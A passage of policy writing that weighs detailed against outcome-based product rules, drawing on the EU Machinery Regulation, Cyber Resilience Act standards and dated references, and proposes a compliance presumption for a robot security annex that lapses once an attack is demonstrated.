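Supporters of detailed rules can point out that such rules let a maker know before building a product whether it will pass. This matters most to small companies, which may not be able to afford a failed test. Clear rules also make compliance easy to check and make it harder for an authority to treat two similar companies differently.

The Machinery Regulation contains a detailed rule on noise. If a machine has no defined workstation, the maker must measure the sound 1 metre from its surface and 1.6 metres above the floor, and state the uncertainty of the result and how the machine was operating. This works well because publishing the method barely changes how much noise a machine makes. An attacker, however, can read a security rule and choose an attack it doesn't cover.

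Outcome rules can cover such methods and leave room for better designs, but they can easily become vague again. The Machinery Regulation's safety requirements are mandatory, but if current technology can't achieve an objective, the maker only has to approach it "as far as possible". The contact clause shouldn't have a similar exception, because a maker could use it to excuse a poor design. A robot that can't meet the limits at 2 m/s can drive more slowly.

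Outcome rules also depend on someone supplying the details in time. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that the Commission asked for around 41 standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act. The last are due by 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the act's main requirements apply.

Laws can refer to such documents by date or version, so that everyone knows which text applies. The EUCC rules do this, and a laboratory that has already started an evaluation can normally finish it under the earlier version. But when the method changes, the law still refers to the old one until somebody updates the reference. An undated reference always means the latest version, which lets a private standards committee change what the law requires.

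The hardest choice in drafting the robot's annex is whether following it should always be enough to comply. If it is, a maker that enables ECC can't be penalized even after researchers defeat ECC, which was the problem with the second version of the clause. But makers lose the predictability that detailed rules are supposed to give them if following the annex never counts toward compliance.

A reasonable compromise is to presume that a maker who follows the annex complies, until someone demonstrates an attack that breaks the contact limits on that model of robot. The presumption would then end immediately for new sales, and the maker would have to slow or park the robots already in service until it had fixed them. It would owe no penalty for relying on the annex before the demonstration. Bans on specific defects, such as shared factory passwords, can stay in the law itself because they are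 easy to check and unlikely to become outdated.
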